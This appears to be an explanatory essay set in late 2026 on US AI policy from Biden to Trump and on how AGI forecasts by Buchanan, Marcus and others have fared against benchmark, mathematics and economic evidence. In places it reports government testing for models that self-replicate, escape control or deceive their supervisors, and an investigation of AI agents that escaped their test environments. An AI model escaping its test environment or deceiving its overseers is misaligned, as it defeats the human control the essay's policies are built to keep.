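On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September, it proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have described what they had done in the past quarter and what they planned for the next six months. Officials could ask about companies' training plans without having a theory of AGI.

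### The institute and the 2024 memorandum

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The institute could not require companies to submit models. In August 2024, it announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed research and testing agreements with it, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

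Biden set out the institute's duties more fully on 24 October 2024 in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which bound agencies but not companies. He directed the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if their developers cooperated. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

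The memorandum also contains the nearest thing to an official forecast. Biden acknowledged that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but wrote that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". He listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger training datasets. He concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This is the first step of the argument Buchanan later made to Klein, stated more cautiously and without a timeframe.

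The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) says the National Security Memorandum on AI rests on the premise that AI will have significant implications for national security and foreign policy "in the near ...". That could be true without AGI, for example if an AI tool became very good at hacking. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and many of those pages set deadlines for officials, but the public text gives no year for AGI.

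### Which steps need AGI to explain them?

A step the government took is evidence that officials expected AGI within years only if they would have been much less likely to take it had they expected an important but ordinary technology. Buying home insurance, for example, doesn't show that a family expects a fire, because families that don't expect one buy it too.

| Step | Whom it bound | How much likelier if officials expected AGI within years |
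| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Nobody | Hardly |
| Chip controls on China, from 2022 | Sellers | Slightly |
| Faster permits for data centers and power, 2024 | Agencies | Slightly |
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations, 2023 | Companies | Somewhat |
| Limits on exporting model weights, 2025 | Companies | Somewhat |
| Attention to self-replication, escape from control and AI that builds AI, 2023–24 | Agencies, and companies that had to report | Much |

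Governments often ask an industry in the news for promises. Buchanan himself defended the chip controls without relying on AGI. The work on permits would make sense in any data center boom, and so would the AI infrastructure order that Biden issued in his last week in office. Biden's stated reasons for the order include competitiveness, jobs and reliable supply chains (Federal Register, 2025).

The last row is different, because officials who thought of AI as better office software would have had little reason to ask whether a model could copy itself, deceive the people supervising it or build its own successors. Some people with influence over these texts clearly took very powerful AI seriously. But officials who gave it a 10 or 20 percent chance would also have wanted these tests, so the tests don't show that the government expected AGI by January 2029.

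To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government expecting AGI would be three times as likely to ask for such tests as one that wasn't, but only half as likely to publish so much about AI without a date for AGI. Together these facts would multiply the odds that the government expected AGI by 1.5, raising a 50 percent estimate to 60 percent. The clauses about runaway models shouldn't each count as separate evidence, because the same few people may have been behind them all.

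### Different offices, different technologies

The administration's published texts contain no open disagreement about when AGI would come, but three parts of the executive branch described AI rather differently between July and October 2024. In July, the Council of Economic Advisers compared AI to the steam engine. In September, the Commerce Department justified its reporting rule by explaining how advanced models could improve tanks, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software. Biden's October memorandum was about AI that kept getting more general.

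These differences may reflect the offices' jobs more than their officials' beliefs. The Defense Production Act allows the government to study whether American industry can support the national defense, so the Commerce Department had to present AI as something that defense manufacturers need. An official who privately expected AGI in 2027 would have written much the same paragraphs. Both the warnings in legal documents and their omission of AGI are therefore poor evidence of what officials privately believed.

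Planning documents are better evidence of what the administration expected, and Biden ordered several in his memorandum. The Council of Economic Advisers was to analyze the market for AI talent, and the National Economic Council was to assess the American AI industry's competitive advantages. Intelligence officials were to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and determine how foreign actors might disrupt them. The safety institute was to report on its tests at least once a year. None of these assignments included a study of when AGI would arrive and what each department should have ready by then, though an administration that took AGI by 2029 as its working assumption would surely have wanted one.

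The memorandum also has a classified annex, which covers hostile uses of AI among other subjects. An intelligence estimate that gives a date for AGI could exist in the annex or elsewhere without the public knowing, but Buchanan has not mentioned one.

A July 2023 White House fact sheet listed $140 million for seven new research institutes, or $20 million each. This spending was not unusual, and an administration that thought AI was promising but did not expect AGI within years might have paid for the institutes too.

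The public evidence suggests that expectations differed across the government. A group in the White House expected AGI, or something close to it. The president signed a text that committed the government to the weaker view that AI would probably keep improving quickly. Other offices treated AI as one more important technology.

### What Trump canceled and what he kept

Buchanan's claim to have laid a foundation is easier to check than anyone's beliefs, because his successors have had nearly two years to use or remove that foundation.

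Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on the day he took office, ending the reporting duty it had created. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the replacement order he issued three days later as effectively ending safety testing requirements.

The memorandum's timing also made the work it ordered vulnerable. Biden signed it 88 days before he left office, so its 90-day deadlines fell two days after the inauguration and its 180-day deadlines fell in April 2025. One deadline, for guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer, was in April 2026. This supports Buchanan's description of the work as a foundation, since his team was mostly writing instructions for others to carry out. But the work also depended on an election 12 days after the signing.

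The diffusion rule lasted only a few months. AI companies disagreed about it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Action Plan Responses*. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top one. Google thought the rule put an unfair burden on American cloud providers, while Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and more resources for the bureau that enforces them. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in spring 2025, according to the website 3DTested. A draft replacement reached White House review, but officials withdrew it on 13 March 2026 without explanation. The withdrawal did not cancel any existing license, according to BTW Media, but it left the administration without a replacement 14 months after Biden's rule took effect.

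The safety institute did much better. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", but its main job hardly changed. Biden had made it AI companies' primary contact in government for voluntary testing, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026, describes almost the same role. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the model itself was capable of. CAISI had also kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, after renegotiating them to suit the new administration's priorities.

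### The return of pre-release review

By spring 2026, Trump administration officials considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos a national security risk because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. The White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic, described this as the revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. The new arrangements went further in one respect, because Biden's order had required companies to share test results but not to let the government examine the models.

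On 2 June 2026, Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that its early-access provisions do not authorize a compulsory licensing system.

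Under the new order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Officials had to define the category by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order did not restore Biden's compute threshold. Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to find out whether it is dangerous than counting the operations used to train it, but it can't identify a dangerous model before the model exists.

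Within weeks Lutnick went much further, using a different power to impose export controls on Anthropic. As a result, the company's Fable and Mythos models were taken down. Biden's team had done nothing so drastic to an American AI company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called the move, in effect, a licensing regime that could eventually reach other labs.

These events make it harder to infer what officials believe from the policies they adopt. Many of Trump's officials had dismissed warnings about powerful AI as exaggerated, but they still adopted pre-release testing, and then a harsher policy, after one model alarmed them. A government can therefore want such testing without expecting AGI, so the Biden team's support for it is weaker evidence that they expected AGI than it might seem. The episode also suggests that officials respond much faster to a danger they can see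 than to a forecast.

Even then, the government had no single view. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models over six months, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Others were working to give more agencies access to Mythos. Axios reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency.

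Buchanan's team deserves some credit for what it left behind, which was modest but useful. When Mythos arrived, the government already had an office with experience testing frontier models and working agreements with two of the companies that built them. The lost reporting duty might also have helped, since Anthropic would probably have had to tell the government about Mythos while still planning its training.

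A new administration can also use the institutions it inherits in ways their builders would dislike. Buchanan told Klein that the institutions were for whoever came next, and that included people with very different ideas about their purpose. Platformer mentions critics who fear that the Trump administration would use a licensing system to block models whose answers it considers "woke".

### The Super Intelligence Force

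On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order is meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that agencies must write "super intelligence" instead and may not acknowledge the older term at all. Taken literally, the order has the US government describe existing AI with a term that researchers reserve for systems far beyond human ability. But officials can adopt a new term without changing their forecasts, so the order is very weak evidence of what they expect.

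At about the same time, the administration presented a one-page accord with the industry. Like the 2023 promises, it has no penalties and no timeline. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. Nvidia and Elon Musk joined them in 2026, while Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 promises, attended but declined to sign. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

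A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which he said was meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Stan reports that the Force has no budget or legal authority, and that one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments.

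The arrangement resembles Buchanan's old position, which also depended more on the chief of staff's support than on formal powers. Another president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Force's first task is to carry out the accord, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, may let the companies set up their own organization for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already work under a self-regulatory body, so the idea would suit a government that regarded AI as an important but ordinary industry.

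## How the forecasts have fared by December 2026

By early December 2026, a little under half of the time Buchanan allowed for had passed. He spoke on 4 March 2025 about a presidential term that ends in January 2029, which was then about 25 months away. Marcus, who disagreed, forecast almost no chance of AGI within two to three years, a period that ends between March 2027 and March 2028.

Buchanan and Marcus could both still be right. Buchanan thought very capable AI was likely, while Marcus denied that AGI was close. Both forecasts would be correct if a model outperformed most accountants and lawyers on set tasks but couldn't learn a new job.

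### The case Marcus made

Marcus cited recent evidence for most of the four weaknesses he saw in AI models. A study by Apple researchers and the test of o1-mini on long multiplication suggested that models couldn't reliably apply abstract rules to unfamiliar cases. His only evidence of unreliable reasoning was that models still made unpredictable errors. He mentioned one measure that put the rate of made-up facts at 33 percent, though he said results varied a lot. He also cited work on sentence structure that he had done with Elliot Murphy and others.

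He used multiplication because it tests generalization directly. Companies don't publish their training data, so in most subjects an outsider can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or repeated it from that data. He acknowledged that o1 did better than GPT-4o in the same study, but pointed out that a good scientific calculator would have got every answer right.

Marcus then considered whether researchers would solve all of the problems within two or three years, solve some of them and take longer over the rest, or never succeed. He thought the first outcome would take something like a miracle and the second was by far the most plausible.

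How strong this argument is depends on whether the four problems are connected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an even chance of being solved by March 2028. If the solutions have nothing to do with one another, the chance of getting all four is small:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, or about 6 percent

If a single advance would solve all four problems, the chance is 50 percent. People who believe in scaling expect something like this, because they think the same training improves many abilities at once. Marcus's complaints about GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were therefore important to his argument. If scaling had stopped producing large improvements, researchers would need a separate invention for each problem, and nobody had produced one in 25 years.

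He also wrote that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks but would not replace the best humans within a few years. He noted that even the most favorable reviewers of Deep Research had seen no "signs of originality".

### Higher scores

Test scores have risen much faster than Marcus's account of scaling suggested they would. On the benchmark from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best score with tools nearly tripled in 21 months. Deep Research scored 26.6 percent a month before the Klein interview, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's score as 74.2 percent. When Phan and colleagues published the benchmark, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set of questions, but it did not use tools, which explain some of the difference between its score and Fable's.

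ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, is closer to what Marcus cared about. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

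Scores depend heavily on the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 63 percent to 99 percent when the testers connected it through software adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent without such a setup and 100 percent with one. The higher scores show what the models can do under good conditions, but an employer who simply puts one to work in an office may get results closer to the lower scores.

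Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing AI company chiefs' hype. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews his own predictions and other people's. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had scored 94 percent by that September, a level he had expected in about 2030. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were further off than AI experts. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect what they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

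Todd was defending his own side of the argument, but readers can look up the forecasts and scores he cites. They count against the idea that company leaders' predictions were mere salesmanship, and against Read, who wrote in the week of the interview that there was growing evidence that progress was slowing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The results in mathematics surprised even the optimists. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some easy ones, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, and AI had since shown that they lie within 3/8. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, that they all lie on the line. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge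 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the maintainers of Lean and its library had verified it.

The evening before the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title plays on a dismissive name that critics gave language models in 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, pointed out that forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it came.

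Professional researchers had forecast later dates. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this rank in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

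Marcus has since called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he denies that it means AGI has arrived. He gives several reasons, some better than others, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026).

The first is that Alpöge guided the work for months, which nobody would have needed to do if Claude were an AGI. His guidance mattered a great deal, though he says Claude pulled far ahead of him near the end. But only a handful of people could have guided that proof, and a system that fell short only of the world's best mathematicians would surely still meet Buchanan's definition. So Alpöge's role is good evidence that Claude can't yet do top research alone, but rather weak evidence about the other work people do.

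Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and had so far yielded no new technique. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. At Marcus's ratio of lines to pages, that is about 1,100 pages, which is still very long, but mathematicians do read books of that length.

His best point is that biology, business and robotics have nothing like the tools Alpöge and Claude used to check their work. They relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more had written over several years. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, whom Marcus quotes, remarked that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or get a corporate tax return right.

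Yudkowsky found the same fact alarming. In his view, the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He also thought it mattered that the problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance, over three decades, as the result that would be a warning. With earlier results, a skeptic could say that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

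Marcus compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which changed little outside chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and drafts documents, so the comparison doesn't fit the model well. It may better fit how models are trained. If they learn most from tasks with checkable answers, they could become superhuman at mathematics and programming while improving much more slowly at tasks like managing people.

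### The four abilities in 2026

The evidence is strongest on the first ability, applying abstractions to new cases. ARC-AGI-3 tests this fairly directly because its environments are supposed to be unlike anything in the training data. Models' scores on it rose from almost nothing to most of the available points in about six months. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the testers' finding that Astra built a compact symbolic description of each environment and used it to plan. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that works this way and called the news extraordinarily vindicating.

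It vindicates Marcus's view of what AI needed but makes his timeline harder to defend, since he had expected AGI to be slow partly because the leading companies were ignoring this approach. Marcus replied that the key question was how robust the new capability was, and that OpenAI had revealed too little about how Astra works for outsiders to know.

Google researchers have published some evidence on robustness. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. A person who understands a question rarely gets it wrong when a detail changes. The models' inconsistency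 is the weakness Marcus described, but the researchers chose questions that were likely to expose it, so the gap on ordinary work could be smaller.

On reasoning, the Riemann proof shows that a model can take part in an enormous chain of correct steps. It doesn't show that the model rarely makes mistakes, because Lean rejects the bad steps and the model can try again. OpenAI's results of October 2026 give some idea of the failures. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that the announcement gave no failure rate. It later emerged that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372:

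372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3 percent

One success in eleven is a remarkably high rate for unsolved problems. An office assistant with that rate would be usable only if its successes were easy to tell from its failures, as they often are in mathematics with the proof checker Lean. Marcus thought the system might be a real step toward AGI or might not generalize at all, which was a reasonable view in October.

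The evidence is mixed on whether models can keep track of things. In one ARC-AGI-3 environment, Astra kept accurate notes on the level it had reached, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, which is a small example of tracking individual objects and their properties. But a model can't track an object it has misperceived, and errors in perceiving images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. More time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Marcus still calls current systems untrustworthy, but he gives no rate for made-up facts in his November essays to compare with the 33 percent he cited in 2025.

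He has said less lately about sentence structure, and he doesn't mention it in any of his pieces on Astra, OpenAI's mathematics or the Riemann proof. This point is harder to score than the others, because models that follow long written instructions must handle a lot of complicated structure, but he says they are still poor at following instructions.

Marcus was right that these problems would not all disappear together, but he was too pessimistic about how quickly the first two would be overcome, and his doubts about scaling have proved the least accurate. Todd expected four sources of progress to keep working through 2028, and so far all four have: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing power used while answering, and software that lets models act as agents.

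### AI that helps to build AI

Progress may also have sped up. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research inside Anthropic. It reviewed performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

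Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the limits of this estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. A year's progress would take about four months at 2.9 but 11 months at 1.1, which would be hardly noticeable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, as well as Anthropic's, for a good part of the conclusion.

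METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. If that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would be multiplying the pace by

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The finding also complicates Buchanan's case. He was right about the direction of progress, but he extrapolated mainly from the growth of computing power. Progress has been faster than the graph he seems to have had in mind would suggest, partly for a reason other than computing power.

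Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecast a year or more earlier because of a single METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that during 2027 a company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss its human researchers than give them up. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only an even chance before 2029. The report has a wide range of uncertainty, and the group admitted that they had published their update in a hurry and might have made modeling errors. I would treat the new date as a sign of how much METR's estimate matters if it is right.

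Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, that Anthropic says AI now leads more than a quarter of its research and development. According to the same article, Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Altman explained that he meant slower progress than is possible, not a halt. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if the companies keep their word, the slowdown could delay AGI past January 2029.

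### Jobs, output and the speed of organizations

The economy has changed much less than the AI models have. Todd writes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Marcus, who disagrees with Todd about nearly everything else, agrees on this. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), a piece mostly about deepfakes, scams and hacking, he says that the effects on employment have "been more modest than some people expected".

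Their agreement also implies something about productivity:

GDP = hours worked × output per hour

If AI hasn't changed GDP or employment much, it can't have changed output per hour much either, unless people are working noticeably shorter weeks. Individual firms and trades may have gained a lot, but the gains are still too small or too scattered to show up in the total.

Use and revenue have grown quickly from a low base. AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had passed $100 billion by July. That is about a third of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and some of the money comes from abroad. Revenue understates the value customers get from a product, but the gap would have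 to be enormous for AI to count as transformative already.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the best explanation for the gap. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than the models' abilities do. A simple calculation shows why they might be right. Suppose an insurance claim takes 100 hours from start to finish, and AI does 30 of those hours' work ten times faster:

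70 + 30/10 = 73 hours

The insurer saves 27 of the 100 hours. A perfect AI that did its share instantly would save only 30, because the other 70 go on inspections, signatures and waiting for the customer to reply. To save more, the company has to redesign the process, and may need a regulator's permission to do it.

This view allows for very large effects eventually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their disagreement with Buchanan would be about whether a change of that size could happen by January 2029. An AGI could reduce the remaining hours of work by doing the inspections, drafting the new procedures and answering the customer. But it could not give itself legal authority to sign, and insurers would still want to see it work for a while before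 trusting it with claims.

Marcus now relies more on financial arguments. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that profits remain elusive, that studies show poor returns for companies that buy AI, and that investors have begun to notice. By 13 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 percent in six months, Oracle's 35 percent and CoreWeave's 54 percent. He concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

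Falling share prices are weak evidence about what AI can do. Internet companies' shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet later changed most of the economy. Share prices still matter for a forecast with a deadline, because frontier training runs depend on outside money. If lenders stop financing data centers in 2027, progress could slow well before Buchanan's forecast period ends, even if every technical trend he relied on was sound.

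### What the forecasting panel expects

The most careful recent forecast of AGI gives dates about 20 years after Buchanan's deadline. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
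- It costs no more than five times as much as the human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it happened, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median date of 2047. The "assuming" matters. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance:

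0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20 percent by 2039

The chance by January 2029 must be much smaller. But the panel's definition requires AGI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every such occupation, so a system could meet Buchanan's definition years earlier.

The panel's recent record is another reason for caution. The experts were asked to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel also answered six months before the Riemann proof. Its members might well give earlier dates now, though moving from 2050 to 2029 would be a very large revision.

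The same experts expect AI's wider effects to come sooner. On average, they gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity. They evidently think AI can transform society without outperforming strong professionals at everything, which is a good reason to score the two claims separately.

### Scoring the forecast

Buchanan never said what would count as "very capable", and Read doubted that anyone could devise a proper test for AGI. Assessing the forecasts therefore requires some judgment about what standard to apply.

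| Reading of the forecast | Where to put the bar | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very capable AI | A general-purpose model does difficult expert work in several fields | Met |
| Transformative AI | Very large effects on the economy and society | Not met |
| AGI | Almost any cognitive task a human can do | Not met |

The first reading has been met with two years to spare. General-purpose models have proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not, found serious flaws in widely used software and done some of the work of AI research. The prediction was risky in March 2025, when many people thought progress was stalling and most forecasters underestimated what was coming. It was still the easiest of the three to get right, because the phrase is loose enough that somewhat slower progress might also have satisfied it.

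Transformative AI hasn't arrived, since output and employment look much as they would have without it. Mathematics has changed radically and computer security is changing fast, but both fields employ few people. Read this way, the forecast could still prove right or wrong by January 2029. Two years is a short time for firms to reorganize, but revenue has exceeded the forecasts, and another doubling of the pace of research would give firms much better tools to reorganize around.

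AGI in Buchanan's sense hasn't arrived either, although Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has claimed that GPT-6 Astra qualifies. Marcus disputes this, and a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 offers a test. The bet covers ten tasks, and as of September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. That was before the October results in mathematics, but a system that could do almost any cognitive task would probably manage a few of the ten.

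The time horizon gives a rough idea of the remaining distance. Todd expected it to reach about six hours by the end of 2026. Someone who learns a new job does work that stretches over months, so take one working month, about 160 hours, as a modest requirement:

160 ÷ 6 ≈ 27, or between four and five doublings

The horizon would have to double about every five months to get there by January 2029. On Todd's figures, it took around eight months to double between spring and the end of 2026. Progress would need to speed up by about half, which is within the range METR reported for Anthropic. Even then, the measure covers only software tasks and allows failure on one task in five, a rate most employers would not accept from an employee.

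AGI by January 2029 therefore looks less likely than not, but "almost zero" would be hard to defend for that date. Marcus gave that figure for an earlier period, ending between March 2027 and March 2028. On the evidence so far, he will probably be right about March 2027. March 2028 is less certain, because the people at the AI Futures Project expect AI to be doing the research by then.
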